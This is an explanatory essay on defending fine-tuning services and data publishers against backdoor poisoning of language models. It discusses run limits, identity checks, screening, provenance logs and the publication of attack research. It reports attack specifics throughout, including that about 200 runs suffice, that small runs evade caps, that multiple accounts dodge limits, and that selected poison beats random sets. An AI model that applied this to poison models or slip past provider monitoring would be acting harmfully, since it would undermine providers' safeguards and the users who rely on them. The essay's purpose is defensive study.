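Detailed losses can help an attacker without access to gradients. Most random poison sets for the refusal backdoor had no success, so success rates couldn't distinguish a set that almost worked from a useless one. The loss on the attacker's answer could tell them apart because it falls gradually as the answer becomes more likely. Muhamed and colleagues found that their predictor relied heavily on a single poisoned example when trained on success rates, but learned patterns that held across many sets when trained on losses.

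But honest customers also need the losses, to tell when to stop training. If the loss on held-out questions starts to rise, the garden centre's model is probably memorising its training pairs instead of learning from them. Finished models may also return the probabilities of their words, which carry similar information. NIST counts how detailed a model's output is, including whether it comes with probabilities, as part of an attacker's access. Hiding only the training losses might therefore inconvenience every customer and barely slow an attacker. Rounding the figures seems a reasonable compromise, although Muhamed and colleagues did not test how precise an attacker needs the losses to be.

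The case for withholding checkpoints is weaker. TracIn and LESS need a checkpoint's parameters, which a customer who can only query the model cannot access. Honest customers use checkpoints to return to a version from before the model overfitted. Defenders use them too. For example, Goodfire traced an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 by comparing published copies of the model from before and after preference training.

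### Large numbers of cheap runs

The evidence is strongest for limiting training runs. Muhamed and colleagues' attack on Kimi-K2.5 needed only the ability to train the model and test it 200 times.

A limit on runs would have to be low to be useful. On the Llama backdoors, a predictor trained on 200 results gave much of the improvement of one trained on 1,500, and results beyond the first 500 added little. A provider that allowed several hundred runs a month would therefore barely hinder an attacker.

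The limit would also have to count small runs. Muhamed and colleagues trained a predictor on about 1,500 small runs of around three minutes each, then used it to choose poison for training runs that took around 40 minutes. They used only about ten of the longer runs to check the predictor's choices, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% for a random set. A cap on spending or total computing time would therefore be most lenient on small runs, which make up most of the attacker's work.

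Honest customers also make many small runs. A company might compare settings, and a researcher might fit a datamodel or measure how easily someone could poison a service. A low default limit that customers can ask to raise would delay this work but not prevent it.

The limit is nearly pointless for an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, because an attacker can do 1,500 small runs on rented hardware for $75 to $150. It matters more for the largest open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi-K2.5, but few people have the hardware to train its trillion parameters, so most would need a hosted service.

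### Who is running the jobs

Suppose a provider allows each account 20 runs a month. An attacker who needs 200 runs would take ten months with one account but only one month with ten. A limit on runs therefore works only to the extent that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

None of the experiments above measured the effect of identity checks. These checks burden people who value their privacy, as well as students and small firms without business documents. A provider could reduce that burden by asking for proof of identity only from customers who make more than a few fine-tuning runs.

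Data publishers face the same problem with contributors. A crowd-work platform can check who its workers are, but an open project such as Wikipedia can't do so without changing its character. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests measures that don't require identity checks. When Wikipedia prepares a copy of its data for publication, it could freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, or copy its pages in a random order. A developer who collects captioned images from the web could trust a caption only if it appears with the image on many sites. These measures force an attacker to control more pages or keep control for longer. The agencies concede that reviewers may miss subtle edits.

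### Published attribution scores

If a data publisher released attribution scores showing how strongly each example supports some behaviour, they would probably help a poisoner very little. Muhamed and colleagues computed such scores for the exact model and backdoor they were attacking, yet gained only a modest and unreliable advantage over random choice. Scores computed for another purpose should be even less useful.

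Rankings of how much ordinary examples weaken a model's refusals need more care, because the top-ranked examples are themselves a damaging training set. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked highest weakened Llama 2's refusals. They had a much smaller effect on several newer models, so even this list may not add much to what an attacker could already do.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Yadav and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can manipulate its influence scores, so outsiders need enough detail to check them. Data owners who are paid according to attribution will want to see their own scores. A publisher could show contributors the scores for their own examples, give auditors the full list, and publish only totals for each source. Totals can be enough to guide a fix, as with OLMo 2, where Goodfire's most effective fix was to drop everything from the four worst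 sources.

### Screening uploads and testing the result

Restrictions can only slow an attacker down, so providers also need to look for poison. The NSA and its partners advise developers to clean their data before every training or fine-tuning run, and to retest the model whenever new data or user feedback is added. A hosted service is well placed to do both, since every job passes through it.

Attackers can evade upload screening, so a provider shouldn't rely on it alone. NIST notes that cleaning the data works better when poison makes up a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. Cleaning is therefore poorly suited to the most worrying fine-tuning attacks, which used two to five examples. Llama Guard also flagged none of He and colleagues' top 100 examples. Screening should still catch crude attempts, and it costs little per job.

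Testing the finished model catches some of what screening misses, because lost refusals show up in the model's answers whatever the training data looked like. OpenAI runs such tests on customers' models, but they can go wrong. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that OpenAI's tests had rejected a version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned on requests to analyse data, with plans for doing so. The developer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and the tests rejected that model too. A reply said that OpenAI had changed the system to stop this happening again.

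The complaint shows how such mistakes can hurt a customer who doesn't know which examples are to blame, though one complaint isn't enough to establish how often they happen. The provider has the model and the data, so it could use attribution to list the examples that contributed most to the failure. But a dishonest customer could use the same list to work out what to change, so a human reviewer could look at it first and decide how much to pass on.

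A standard safety test will also miss most backdoors, because its questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. Customers know better than the provider what their model should do, so they need their own tests. OpenAI tells customers to set these up before they invest in fine-tuning. However, according to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI has scheduled its testing platform, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and directs users to another tool.

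### Records of where data came from

The NSA guidance recommends a log of every change to a dataset, which people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes the data signs the new version cryptographically. The developer checks the signatures before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and looks for what changed.

For the garden centre, this could be as simple as recording who wrote each of the 10,000 pairs and who edited them later. The record wouldn't reveal that a pair about balconies is poison, since the prankster may have signed it with their real name. But once somebody has traced the sunflower habit to one worker, the garden centre can use the record to find and remove the other pairs that worker wrote or edited. NIST describes this kind of tracing as an extra layer of defence for when prevention has failed.

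Data publishers can also protect files after they have checked them. Many large image datasets are only lists of web links, and if the owner of a linked site lets its address expire, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The NSA and its partners say that buying enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. They advise publishers to list a hash for each file, a short code computed from its contents. Developers can then recompute the code when they download the file and discard it if the codes differ. This takes little effort, including for honest users, but it detects only changes made after publication.

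The agencies also suggest that developers ask suppliers to certify that the data contains no known compromised material. This is a weak promise because it covers only known material, and most suppliers have no reliable way to find a well-made poison set.

### Watching for repeated jobs

A search for strong poison sets looks unusual to the provider. Muhamed and colleagues' experiment on Kimi-K2.5 used about 200 fine-tuning jobs that shared the same 200 clean pairs and differed in only two examples. A provider could compare each upload with the customer's earlier ones and count how many are nearly identical.

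One of the few real poisoning incidents that NIST lists also involved repeated submissions. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that helps identify malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that family of programs. The submissions were samples for one system to learn from rather than separate training jobs, but in both cases the repetition was easier to notice than anything wrong with a single submission.

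Legitimate customers can also train on many slightly different datasets. A company might do so to find out which examples help its model, and a researcher might do so to test a defence. A run of near-identical jobs is therefore a reason to ask the customer what they are doing, but not enough to close the account. Muhamed and colleagues did not study this kind of monitoring, so its error rate is unknown.

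### Testing against strong poison sets

Before relying on any of these measures, a provider should try to poison its own service. The usual test plants randomly chosen examples, which can be badly misleading. Since 82% of random sets for the refusal backdoor had no success, the chance that a test with $n$ random sets finds nothing at all is

$$P(\text{no success}) = 0.82^n$$

This is 37% with five sets. Strong sets are much rarer. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, and a tester who tried 100 of them would have had only a 1 in 15 chance of including the best one.

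Muhamed and colleagues argue that a claim about how vulnerable a system is means little without saying how hard the attacker searched. Across their three Llama backdoors, random sets had an average success rate of 24%, while the learned predictor reached 77% with 1,500 trials and 81% with 3,000. Even 81% is only the highest rate found so far. For the compliance backdoor, a search that tested every possible addition at each step stopped at 61%, while the predictor reached 74%. Providers should therefore report the number of trials along with the success rate, and treat that rate as a minimum.

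The history of other defences also supports harder tests. NIST describes how researchers broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each, and how another team got past 10 methods of detecting manipulated inputs. Those defences dealt with inputs that fool a finished model rather than with poison, but testing a poisoning defence only against random sets has the same weakness. However, a defence that fails against random poison won't necessarily do worse against selected poison. Muhamed and colleagues never ran their strongest sets against data filters, so this still has to be tested.

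One small benchmark took about 76 hours on a single processor, which a large provider can easily supply. Independent researchers may find this harder, especially if the provider limits their runs, so providers should make exceptions to those limits for them.

### What providers do now

OpenAI has gone further than any of these limits by closing its self-service fine-tuning altogether. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Souly and colleagues had poisoned through the service.

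OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company was worried about poisoning. The closure does end practice runs on OpenAI's models through that service, but it also hurts honest customers. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retires the model.

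Other companies have kept fine-tuning available. Microsoft extended it for existing customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and said it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those models from April 2026. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5 through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab. An attacker who loses access to one service can therefore move to another. That may not help if the victim uses a different model, because poison sets selected on one model beat random sets on other models only slightly more often than chance.

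### What official texts require

Of the three official texts, only the EU's AI Act has legal force. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must, where appropriate, have measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or any pre-trained components (model poisoning).

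These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. For uses such as employment, education and credit, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

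The garden centre's assistant probably wouldn't fall under the article, because recommending sunflowers isn't a high-risk use. For systems that do, the article doesn't specify how strong an attack they must withstand, or whether a test with random poison would be enough. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but these may not cover poisoning, which the article deals with under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal problems and shortcomings in both this article and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

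In its voluntary taxonomy, NIST counts both open weights and public fine-tuning services as ways for attackers to gain control over a model's parameters, and lists removing refusals as one use of that control. To counter poisoning, NIST recommends access controls on training data, data cleaning, records of origin and hashes. But it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and advises developers to design applications on the assumption that they can't fully trust the model. For the garden centre, that could mean never letting the assistant place orders or change prices on its own.

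The NSA guidance is more practical, but some of its advice suits backdoors poorly. It suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison, if there are few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor persisted after a hundredfold increase in clean data, and extra clean data only partly stopped Muhamed and colleagues' attacks when training used small batches. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and slow ones as a sign that the world has changed, but a backdoored model may show no change until somebody uses the trigger.

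Limits on training runs have the most direct evidence of any restriction, but neither Article 15 nor the NSA guidance mentions them. Both predate the experiments that provided that evidence.

### Publishing attack research

Rosser and colleagues released the code for Infusion. Muhamed and colleagues also released their code, including the program that trains the predictor, but withheld the finished poison sets and the backdoored models. Their published candidate examples contain no triggers. In the experiment where a model produced a malicious command, they used a web address reserved for examples and never ran the command.

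The researchers acknowledge that attackers could adapt the method to target fine-tuning services, and give three reasons for publishing it anyway. Many defences have been tested only against random or lightly optimised poison, so defenders need a stronger test. Measuring what an attack requires lets providers plan for realistic attackers. And developers already train on data they can't trust, so the researchers say they are measuring an existing danger, not creating one.

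The first reason is strong because random tests greatly understate the risk. The third is less convincing. The weakness did exist before, but the paper's main result is a method that finds much stronger poison sets than earlier methods did, and an attacker who downloads the code can use it too.

Withholding the poison sets probably helps, because it stops people with little skill from using them directly and keeps them out of files that other developers might collect as training data. But it offers little protection when the code is public, since anyone with $150 and some experience can make new sets. It also means that defenders have to spend the same amount to make their own sets for testing filters.

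The alternative is staged release, in which researchers first give the full method to providers and trusted defenders, then publish it months later. None of the poisoning researchers above argue for this outright, though Muhamed et al. come closest by withholding their poison sets. To justify publishing, He et al. said their method gave nobody access to new harmful abilities. That reasoning implies more caution with methods that do.

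Staged release makes the most sense when defenders can use the delay to fix something. Software companies use it to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Nobody can repair a language model's tendency to learn from its training data, so for attacks on open-weight models a delay would mostly hold back independent defenders. But if an attack depends on hundreds of runs through a hosted service, the provider could lower its limits and start watching for repeated jobs before the code comes out. Giving the main providers a few months' notice of such an attack would be a small burden on researchers and could make the published code less useful to attackers.
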